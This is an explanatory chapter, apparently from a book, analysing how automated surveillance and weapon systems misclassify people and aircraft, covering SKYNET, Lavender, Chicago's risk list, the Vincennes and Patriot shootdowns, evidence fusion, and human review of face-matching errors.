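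### From phone logs to a ranked list

Phone companies log which phone contacted which, when, and through which mast. These records, called metadata, don't include what people said. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked slides from June 2012 in which analysts describe scanning the metadata of about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides.

The analysts described each phone by 80 numbers, called features. One was the number of different masts the phone had used, because the known couriers travelled more than most people. A second set of slides, also from The Intercept, lists other signs that interested the NSA, such as round trips from Peshawar to Lahore, overnight stays, visits to airports, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and phones that only received calls.

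The software also needed labelled examples to learn from. The analysts used seven phones that they attributed to couriers and 100,000 randomly chosen phones that they assumed did not belong to couriers. One or two of the random phones might have belonged to couriers, but couriers are so rare that the assumption introduces little error.

The simplest method they tried averages the couriers' features into one typical courier and measures how far each phone is from it. A common measure of distance is

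*d* = √(Σ ((*x*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ) / *s*ⱼ)²)

Here *x*ⱼ is the phone's value for feature *j*, *c*ⱼ is the couriers' average, and *s*ⱼ is how widely that feature usually varies. Including *s*ⱼ keeps features with large numbers from dominating the others. The phones with the smallest *d* go to the top of the list.

A random forest, the method the analysts preferred, builds many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone used more than 40 masts in a month and made fewer than five calls. For each tree, the software chooses tests that separate the couriers' phones from the others in a random portion of the data. Each tree then classifies a phone as a courier's or not, and the phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. The software ranks all the phones by score, someone picks a cut-off, and every phone above it goes on the list.

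### Seven couriers among 55 million phones

To test a method, the analysts trained the software on six of the seven couriers' phones and checked how highly the seventh scored. They repeated this for each phone. The slides give the false alarm rate at the cut-off that misses half the couriers. The table's third column shows that rate multiplied by 55 million.

| Method | False alarm rate | Phones wrongly flagged in 55 million | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
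|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average courier | 20% | 11 million | not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

For the extra examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns.

*Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) concludes that the programme may have wrongly labelled up to 99,000 Pakistanis as terrorists. It notes that an error rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good in a spam filter. However, the 99,000 are phones, and one person may own several. The slides also don't show the NSA applying the cut-off behind this figure to the whole country, and they concentrate on the highest-scoring phones.

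The base rate is still a serious problem because couriers are rare. Suppose 100 of the 55 million phones belong to couriers and the software finds 50 of them. About one flagged phone in 2,000 would be a courier's at the higher false alarm rate, and about one in 90 at the lower rate.

The best evidence for the method is that 21 of the 500 phones on the software's list were already under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and the software had clearly picked up some real pattern. But the other 479 phones, 96% of the list, were not under surveillance, and being under surveillance doesn't make someone a courier. In an accompanying article, The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

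### A test that seven phones cannot carry

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the test in 2016, arguing in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that the NSA had too few known terrorists to train or test a model. With seven couriers, the cut-off that misses half of them depends largely on the middle courier's score. If the software missed four of the seven, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 90%, even if the seven were typical couriers.

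Training on so few examples also makes overfitting more likely, which means learning accidental features of the examples instead of the pattern behind them. Suppose half of all phones have a certain trait, such as no calls on Tuesdays. The chance that six unrelated phones all have it is about 1 in 64. If the software checks 80 such traits, it will find about one that all six couriers share by chance, and it might then flag strangers who have it.

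Ball's harshest criticism was that the NSA's assessment of the model was worthless if the agency had tested it on the same records it used for training. According to the slides, the analysts avoided this problem for the couriers by holding each one back from training in turn. The slides don't show whether the analysts used the same 100,000 random phones for both training and testing. If they did, the model had already been trained to classify those phones as innocent, and the measured false alarm rate would be too low.

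The extra examples raise a different doubt, because the analysts had selected them partly for their travel patterns. The software could therefore score well by reproducing the analysts' assumptions about how couriers travel. Adding the examples also worsened another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, which fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranking. With seven couriers, a value of 1/14 could mean that one came second and the other six were far down the list.

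### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the phone that scored highest among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The phone probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders. The slide labels him a "member of Al-Qa'ida" and lists Al Jazeera as his employer. Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to the group.

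Zaidan's work explains his score. A reporter covering al-Qaeda and the Taliban travels to the same cities as their couriers and contacts some of the same people. CPJ (2015), a group that defends press freedom, notes that journalists in Pakistan routinely interview the Taliban and other militants. Hosni and Vulpiani add that Zaidan was "linked" to al-Qaeda in that he had met its leader. The software could detect the link, but the phone records gave little indication of whether it came from journalism or membership.

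The slide shows, however, that Zaidan already had a number in the US government's database of terrorism suspects, so the accusation did not originate with SKYNET. The Intercept found no evidence in the presentation to explain why he was listed. An analyst who saw the watchlist entry beside the high score could easily have treated one as confirming the other. But if Zaidan's contacts with militants had led to both, neither was independent evidence for the other.

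### Leads for analysts

Defenders of such programmes reply that a score is only a lead. The second set of slides calls for a "human in the loop" to evaluate the travel reports and decide which ones matter. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets on its own and was much more likely one source of intelligence among several. Popular Science points out that US drone strikes in Pakistan had killed 3,994 people since 2004, far fewer than 99,000, so the government was evidently not treating every flagged phone as a target.

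Phone records could also help find the right person. The Intercept reported that a courier's calling patterns helped the CIA find bin Laden's hiding place.

Nobody outside the agencies knows what happened to the people on SKYNET's list. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions. Michael Hayden, its former director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark shows that phone data contributed to strikes, but not that SKYNET's scores did. Just Security warns that uncritically accepting a computer's selection of targets raises nearly the same legal concerns as using an autonomous weapon. An armed robot that took its targets from such a list would shoot people who had only been flagged as leads.

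### Lavender

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the military did use Lavender's list to choose whom to bomb, according to *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. They said that the software learned from data on known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The number changed when the army raised or lowered the rating it required.

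The sources said the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists and did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. According to a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes the same source as saying he had "zero added-value as a human". At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

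The reported error rate comes from a check of a random sample. Ynetnews writes that, according to the sources, the intelligence unit found Lavender to be 90% accurate and the army then approved its extensive use. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. The software would then have wrongly flagged about 0.17% of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, which is almost exactly SKYNET's false alarm rate with the random forest. Lavender's share of correct names could still be much higher than SKYNET's because there were tens of thousands of militants in Gaza but very few al-Qaeda couriers.

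The Israeli military rejects this account. On the day the article appeared, it denied using artificial intelligence to designate people as targets (The Washington Times, 2024). In a statement to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also said that analysts must examine each target independently.

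No independent investigator has established which account is right or verified the 37,000 names, the 10% error rate or the 20 seconds. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems. The Guardian published similar testimony at the same time, but Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, so the Guardian's report is not separate confirmation.

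Both sides agree that a system called Lavender combines intelligence about individuals from several sources. Even if it is only a database, a wrong link in it can mislead the analyst who consults it. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

People can also blame software too quickly. In February 2026, American forces hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 175 people, most of them girls aged seven to 12. Many journalists suspected that a chatbot was to blame. Baker (2026) argues in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that language models had nothing to do with the targeting and that people's choices over many years led to the strike.

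### Contact, borrowed phones and civilian jobs

The data used to train such a system rarely records what its developers want to know, so they use a proxy label, something they can record instead. To find couriers, the NSA used phones from reports containing the word "courier". One of +972's sources complained that Lavender's developers had applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained on such labels will flag more civil defence workers. If the people checking its accuracy use the same loose definition, they will count those flags as correct, and a better classifier will reproduce the mistake more closely.

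Even a correct label of someone as a member of a suspect network doesn't show what he is doing now. Just Security points out that membership alone does not make a person a lawful target, because under the laws of war much depends on what he does.

Tracking people by their phones adds another source of error. The NSA ranked phone numbers and SIM cards, not people, so if a militant sells his handset or gives it to his brother, the new owner may inherit the score. According to +972's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged Gazans who were using a device that once belonged to a Hamas operative. In its slides, the NSA told analysts to look for shared handsets, so the agency knew that phones change hands.

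The same confusion between a phone and its owner can occur at the moment of attack. The Conversation describes a reported companion system, Where's Daddy?, which tracks people on Lavender's list and alerts the military when they return home. If the system tracks a man's phone, it can report that he has come home when only his son has come back with it.

Many civilians also produce suspicious-looking data. Lorry drivers' phones connect to many masts, and the drivers often spend the night away from home. Aid workers change SIM cards when they cross a border, and somebody short of money may receive calls but not make them, because making them costs more. Lavender reportedly mistook police and civil defence workers for militants because they communicated in similar ways. If the training data contains few lorry drivers, the software has little chance to learn that lorry driving is a common explanation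 for such travel.

### When more data means more coincidences

Merging more databases can fail to protect the innocent, even though a person then has to match several suspicious signs at once. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows how, using a hypothetical system that checks 1,000 attributes, such as having been near a crime scene. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 particular attributes is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁵, which is effectively zero.

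But a system may flag anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, and there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches λ = 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes on average. When matches are rare and independent, the number of matches *X* roughly follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*X* = *j*) = e^(−λ) λ^*j* / *j*!

The probabilities for *j* = 15 and above add up to 0.000226, so in a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

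If the rule stays the same, adding data flags far more innocent people. Doubling the number of attributes to 2,000 raises λ to 10 and the chance of reaching 15 matches to 8.3%. The number of innocent people flagged would rise from 226 to about 83,000.

People the authorities watch more closely face the same increase. Someone who lives in a district full of cameras might match each attribute 1% of the time instead of 0.5%. His λ would also be 10, so he would be about 370 times as likely to be flagged as someone elsewhere, although the cameras recorded only twice as many coincidences. A lorry driver's or reporter's work can put him in the same position.

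Pollanen goes further and argues that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. But in his own example, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would cut false alerts from 226 per million people to fewer than one. It would also miss every culprit with fewer than 20 matches, so whether the higher threshold works depends on how many matches real culprits produce, which his calculation leaves out. The model also treats each match as independent, but in real data one fact, such as a job at an airport, can produce a dozen matches. The formula would therefore underestimate how many innocent people reach 15.

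### Air passengers and Chicago's risk list

European police already use software to check airlines' passenger records against databases and preset criteria. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed this system within limits. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had cleared at least five of every six people the software had flagged. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the court for not addressing the base-rate problem behind such numbers. The reviews show that people can catch most of the errors if they have time to check before anyone acts.

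Chicago's police department ranked people by their risk of involvement in shootings on its Strategic Subject List, which began in 2013 with 426 people. Independent researchers evaluated the programme. The first version of the list estimated who was likely to be killed, mainly from records linking people to earlier homicide victims through shared arrests. The police intended to warn those at risk and offer them help.

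*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, RAND Corporation, 2016) compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city's homicide trend did not change. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used this list of possible victims to look for suspects in unsolved shootings.

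The ranking did have predictive value. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago between March 2013 and March 2014, three were among the 426 on the list. People on the list were killed at about 47 times the rate for the whole city, though with so few deaths the true ratio could be very different. But the list missed more than 99% of the victims, and more than 99% of the people on it were not killed.

Later versions scored almost 400,000 people and also estimated their risk of committing violence. The department abandoned the programme in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general said the scores were unreliable and warned that the models could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. A wrongful arrest like Robert Dillon's could therefore have raised an innocent man's score and brought the police back to him.

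## Combining sensors and firing automatically: USS Vincennes and the Patriot missile

Air-defence crews also act on merged data, often within minutes or seconds, and they have shot down harmless aircraft. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes misreported correct data from the ship's computer and shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 March 2003 the computer of an American Patriot missile battery misclassified a British Tornado jet over Kuwait. The battery's crew trusted the classification and destroyed the jet, killing both people on board.

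### From sensor reports to a response

Data fusion merges reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is there. A weapon system that uses it works in four steps, and each can fail.

1. Sensors report. A radar measures an object's distance, direction and height, and a radio query asks an aircraft to identify itself. A friendly aircraft with a broken radio sends no answer.
2. The software assigns each report to a track, the running record of one object. It may attach a report about one aircraft to the track of another.
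3. The software or an operator classifies the track, for example as an airliner or a missile. The definition of "missile" may be so broad that a descending jet fits it.
4. The class triggers a response, such as a warning or a launch. The response may come before anyone has time to notice an earlier mistake.

To assign a report, the software predicts where each object should be by now and measures how far the report is from the prediction:

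*d* = |*z* − *p*| / *s*

Here *z* is the measured value, *p* is the predicted value, and *s* is the typical size of the error. If the software predicts a height of 10,000 feet, the radar measures 10,300 and *s* is 200, then *d* is 1.5. The software might accept reports with a *d* below 3 and assign each one to the closest track.

A robot tracking people on a street has many chances to confuse them. Suppose it is tracking two men who walk towards each other behind a parked van, one of them holding a knife. Behind the van, both turn round and go back the way they came. Software that predicts people will keep walking in a straight line will swap the two tracks, and the label "knife" will move to the unarmed man. Every later report about the unarmed man will go into the armed man's record.

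### A signal from the runway

Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between the first radar contact and the missile's impact, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and missiles, recorded the sensor data and the buttons that many operators pressed, so investigators could compare the computer's data with what the crew reported. Captain William Rogers, not Aegis, decided to fire, and he turned the firing key.

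The first serious error concerned identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries an aircraft by radio and receives a code in reply. Civilian and military aircraft both send Mode III codes, but only military aircraft send Mode II codes. The crew of Vincennes had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters used Mode II code 1100. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, but an operator on the ship saw 1100 on his display and announced that the aircraft was an F-14.

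The investigators concluded that he had attached another aircraft's signal to the airliner. His display showed replies from a small area that he had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the area. At 300 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in that time, so his display was still showing replies from the airport after the airliner had left. A military aircraft on the ground there probably sent the code. Its signal could reach the ship because the weather that day bent radio waves along the surface.

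The ship's main computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner's track. But crew members repeated "F-14" over the internal voice circuits, and one of them added the label to a large screen. Several believed the ship's intelligence team had identified the plane as an F-14, which the team denied.

Someone also checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) attributes this to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's 27-minute delay. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the label did not change.

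Rogers told his superior that an F-14 was approaching and that he intended to fire. The superior agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no time to verify the report, so his approval added no evidence about the aircraft.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the mistaken signal was not critical. Without it, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Regional instructions classified every track that began in Iran in a similar way, and General George Crist, the regional commander, said he would have them corrected. Crowe may be right about the signal, but that makes the default classification a bigger problem, because an unidentified aircraft that is assumed hostile can become a target without any sensor error.

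### A climb reported as a descent

As the airliner approached, an operator reported that it was descending, but the ship's data showed it climbing until impact. The table compares those data with the heights that three crew members later remembered.

| Distance from Vincennes, in nautical miles | Height in the ship's data, in feet | Height a crew member remembered, in feet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
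| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | about 13,000 | 7,800 |

Investigators found that the altitudes reported to Rogers were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist helped the investigators explain the discrepancy. A gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The crew also expected an attack, because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. The investigators concluded that, under this stress, the operator who reported the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

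They also considered that the operator may have made a simpler mistake, either by reading out only the aircraft's decreasing distance, which others mistook for altitude, or by confusing the two numbers on his screen. A call of "eleven, ten, nine" could mean miles or thousands of feet.

Some of the heights that crew members remembered may have been from after the missile hit. One crew member recalled 7,800 feet at a distance of six miles. The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after impact, as it fell towards the sea.

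The officer advising Rogers on air threats could have checked the height on a screen in front of him. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. This was the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone.

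The ship's displays made an aircraft's height harder to check than necessary. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show height in real time, so they had to look at smaller screens or listen to colleagues. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that vital information be separated from the rest.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". The mistake also reached the public when Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that investigators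 found it was climbing, slower and inside the corridor.

### Two aircraft called 4474

Rogers later offered a different explanation, in which the crew reported real data about the wrong aircraft. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner's track 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same airliner over a shared data link as 4131. The computer on Vincennes correctly treated the two tracks as one aircraft and kept the number 4131. About three minutes later, a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

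In Cox's account, Rogers asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was correct for the new 4474, an American jet approaching its carrier, but Rogers would have taken it to mean the aircraft flying towards him.

Dotterway's (1992) master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, supports Rogers. She interviewed him and used statistical methods to compare the ship's data with witnesses' recollections. She concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the navy believed.

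The recorded speeds give this account some support. Shortly before the airliner came within 20 miles, someone on Vincennes briefly selected 4474 on his console, which showed a speed of 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450. Some also remembered the airliner starting to descend at 20 to 25 miles, at about the time someone had 4474 on a screen.

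The timing of the last reports fits less well. The ship's computer dropped 4474 about 40 seconds after the crew member selected it, apparently before the descent reports, which investigators place in the final half-minute. The investigators rejected a mix-up of tracks because they found no moment when two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that doesn't rule out someone asking about the old number. Both explanations could be partly right, since a crew expecting an attack would be less likely to question a report that a climbing aircraft had suddenly begun to dive.

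A robot's operator could make the same mistake by asking about "person 12" after the software has given that number to someone else. The software could prevent this by never reusing a number during an incident and by showing the new number to anyone who uses an old one.

### Sixteen reasons to fire

The navy's investigation lists 16 grounds for Rogers's decision, but a long list can still be weak evidence. As with the fields compared in record linkage, each ground points to a fighter only to the extent that it is more likely with a fighter than with an airliner. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the aircraft is a fighter, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

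Several of the 16 grounds have a ratio near 1. The aircraft had taken off from an airport that fighters and airliners shared. It was heading towards the ship, but the ship was almost under the airliner's normal route. Vincennes detected no radar signals from it, and the investigators noted that an F-14 can fly with its radar off. An airliner's weather radar would also have been hard to detect from the ship's position, so the lack of signals did little to show whether the aircraft was a fighter or an airliner.

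The aircraft also did not answer repeated radio warnings, which is somewhat stronger evidence. But according to Cox, the warnings went out on distress frequencies, not on those used by air traffic control. Nobody knows whether the pilot heard them. He was busy climbing and talking to controllers, and a warning to an "Iranian F-14" would not have sounded as if it was meant for him.

Other grounds concerned the general situation rather than this aircraft. They included the holiday warning, an Iranian air operation in April and the 1987 attack on another American ship, USS Stark. These were reasons to think an attack more likely from the start, but they couldn't help the crew tell whether this aircraft was an attacker or an airliner.

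The captain of USS Sides, David Carlson, reached a different conclusion with less advanced equipment. Cox writes that Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily, sent no signals typical of an F-14 and did not react when he pointed his missile radar at it. He assumed that Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his judgement, so the best contrary evidence never reached Rogers. The navy's investigation more cautiously records that Carlson considered the aircraft no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship.

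### A Tornado that fitted the definition of a missile

The Patriot battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado returning from a mission. The computer displayed the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar signals) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

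The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they answered IFF. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent towards its base. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria help detect unfamiliar missiles, but they also match more of the aircraft that fly over a battery every day.

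The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, so it did not send the encrypted reply, called Mode 4, that would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The navigator had checked that the switches were in the right position, but the cockpit did not necessarily warn the crew of such failures. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew it had failed.

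All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, perhaps because it had poor communications with its headquarters. Investigators concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Loading them might not have saved this aircraft, however, because a single power failure could have disabled both modes.

How strongly silence suggests a missile depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to answer. Suppose a hostile missile never replies. If 1% of friendly aircraft don't reply either, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 100, but if 10% don't reply, the factor is only 10. Asking again adds little, because a transponder without power will fail to answer every time. In the 1% case, a system that treated three unanswered queries as independent would multiply the odds by a million (100 × 100 × 100), when the evidence supports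 a factor of about 100.

The crew could approve or reject the computer's classification, but they had little information to challenge it with. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

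The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including closer coordination between the people who plan flights and those who control the airspace. The commander who reviewed it added that pilots should test their IFF with a controller after take-off, and that cockpits should warn them of every type of IFF failure. These two checks could alert pilots to a failure before they fly past a missile battery.

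### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot missiles hit another friendly aircraft in the war besides the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes two Patriot firings at coalition aircraft, which killed three people. The computer had misclassified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names one of the three dead as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system.

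Patriot also did the job the army had sent it to do. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken firings in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 0.005%. But if Patriot crews engaged nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, 18% of those 11 targets were friendly. Western Australia's face-recognition trial had a similar gap between its two error rates. The panel estimated that, with some 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of occasions on which a battery detected a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

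The panel found that Patriot's operation was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust its software. The panel accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, since people cannot assess many fast missiles at once. In Iraq, however, there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which would require different software, displays and training.

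It also called for repairs to Mode 4, better sharing of radar tracks between systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Mode 4 had already performed poorly in many exercises, and the panel was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Giving operators more control would not have helped much if they still saw the wrong symbol and received no reply. Shared tracks could have shown the Tornado as part of a group of friendly aircraft coming home.

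### Evidence counted twice

When several reports agree, a fusion system must account for whether they are independent. In his review of the Vincennes case, Crowe noted that three other crew members had supported the report of a descent, but he could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion separately or merely heard it from the first man.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose the odds that a passer-by is a dangerous fugitive are 1 to 10,000, and two sources each make this 100 times as likely. If the sources are independent, the calculation is

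1/10,000 × 100 × 100 = 1

The odds are now even, which means a 50% chance. If the second source only repeats the first, it adds nothing:

1/10,000 × 100 × 1 = 1/100

The odds are 1 to 100, a chance of about 1%. A system that mistakes the repetition for independent evidence will overstate the danger about fiftyfold. If it finds a third copy and multiplies the odds by 100 again, it will calculate a 99% chance of danger when the real chance is still about 1%.

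A police robot could make this mistake through an ordinary filing error. Suppose a clerk attaches an innocent man's photograph to a warrant for an armed robber. The robot's software correctly matches the man's face to the photograph, then looks up the warrant and finds a warning that the wanted person is armed. The match and the warning both come from the same wrong record, though they appear to be two separate pieces of evidence.

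Even if the filing were correct and the software had confused two faces, the flag would not be evidence that the match was right. If everyone on the robot's watchlist has a warning on file, every match will come with a warning, whether it is right or wrong, so the flag's likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The flag can indicate how dangerous the wanted person is, but not whether he is the man in front of the camera.

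Many sources are only partly independent. Suppose each of two databases flags every dangerous person and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. If they share some records, the second may wrongly flag 20% of the harmless people whom the first wrongly flagged. The second flag multiplies the odds that the person is dangerous by only 5 (1 ÷ 0.2), giving final odds of 1 to 20, or a chance of about 5%.

Labelling each report with its original source would let the robot count that source only once. Copying often removes these labels. Police in two Maryland counties, for example, received the name of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother, without any mention of the face search that produced it. When a report's source is unknown, the cautious assumption is that it repeats something already counted. New evidence would have to come from a separate source, such as a fingerprint check or an officer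 who knows the person.

### How far aircraft resemble people in a street

In some ways a robot in a street would have a harder task than an air-defence crew. Unlike aircraft, pedestrians don't carry transponders or follow published routes and timetables. Aircraft also usually fly far apart, while pedestrians constantly disappear behind one another, so a robot would have more chances to swap two tracks. A raised arm is also harder to interpret than an aircraft's change in altitude.

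The robot would have less reason to hurry than either crew, though. Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was responsible for the lives of his crew. The Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them. A robot unsure about a person can back away or risk being damaged, although delay could still lead to deaths if that person is attacking someone else.

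Police also operate under different law from the military. Under the American rules in the Gulf, commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, and under the rules in Kuwait, a battery could defend itself against an approaching missile. Police need an imminent danger to life before using lethal force. Walking towards a robot without answering it, as a deaf person might, is not such a danger.

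## Can a person catch the machine's error? Experiments on human review

The crew of the Patriot battery in Kuwait could have rejected their computer's classification of the Tornado, but they fired. Many plans for armed robots also rely on human approval as a safeguard. Experiments with faces, aircraft and simulated drone strikes give some idea of how often people catch a machine's mistakes.

### False matches on a tablet

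*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether untrained people notice when a commercial face matcher has confused two strangers. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsored the study. The researchers ran four algorithms of similar accuracy on passport-style photographs of 2,087 people, which gave almost nine million comparisons.

The algorithms' similarity scores were not comparable, so the researchers set thresholds by false match rate, from one in 1,000 to one in a million. They sorted the false matches into three bands between these thresholds and took each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs from each band.

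The 801 reviewers each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. They had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's verdict. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

| False match rate at the edges of the band | False matches that reviewers accepted | False matches that reviewers caught |
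|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% |

The paper gives the top and bottom rows directly, and the middle row follows from its other statistics. Its discussion says that detection "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, but its own figures show a fall from about 91% to 79%, so the share of missed errors more than doubled.

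Reviewers could avoid accepting any false match by always answering "different", so the researchers also calculated their sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of same-person pairs that reviewers accept, *F* is the share of different-person pairs that they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a *d*′ of 0. The reviewers' *d*′ fell from 1.81 in the loosest band to 1.24 in the strictest, so they got worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. They also recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs.

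### Why the remaining errors are harder

Reviewers probably did worse in the strictest band because a strict threshold filters out strangers who look only roughly alike and leaves the near-doubles. The study's photographs all had the same pose, lighting and quality, which supports this explanation by ruling out blur and shadow as causes.

Argueta and colleagues describe a similar result with trained examiners, who picked faces from lists that software produced. Newer, more accurate software made their task harder because its lists contained more convincing look-alikes.

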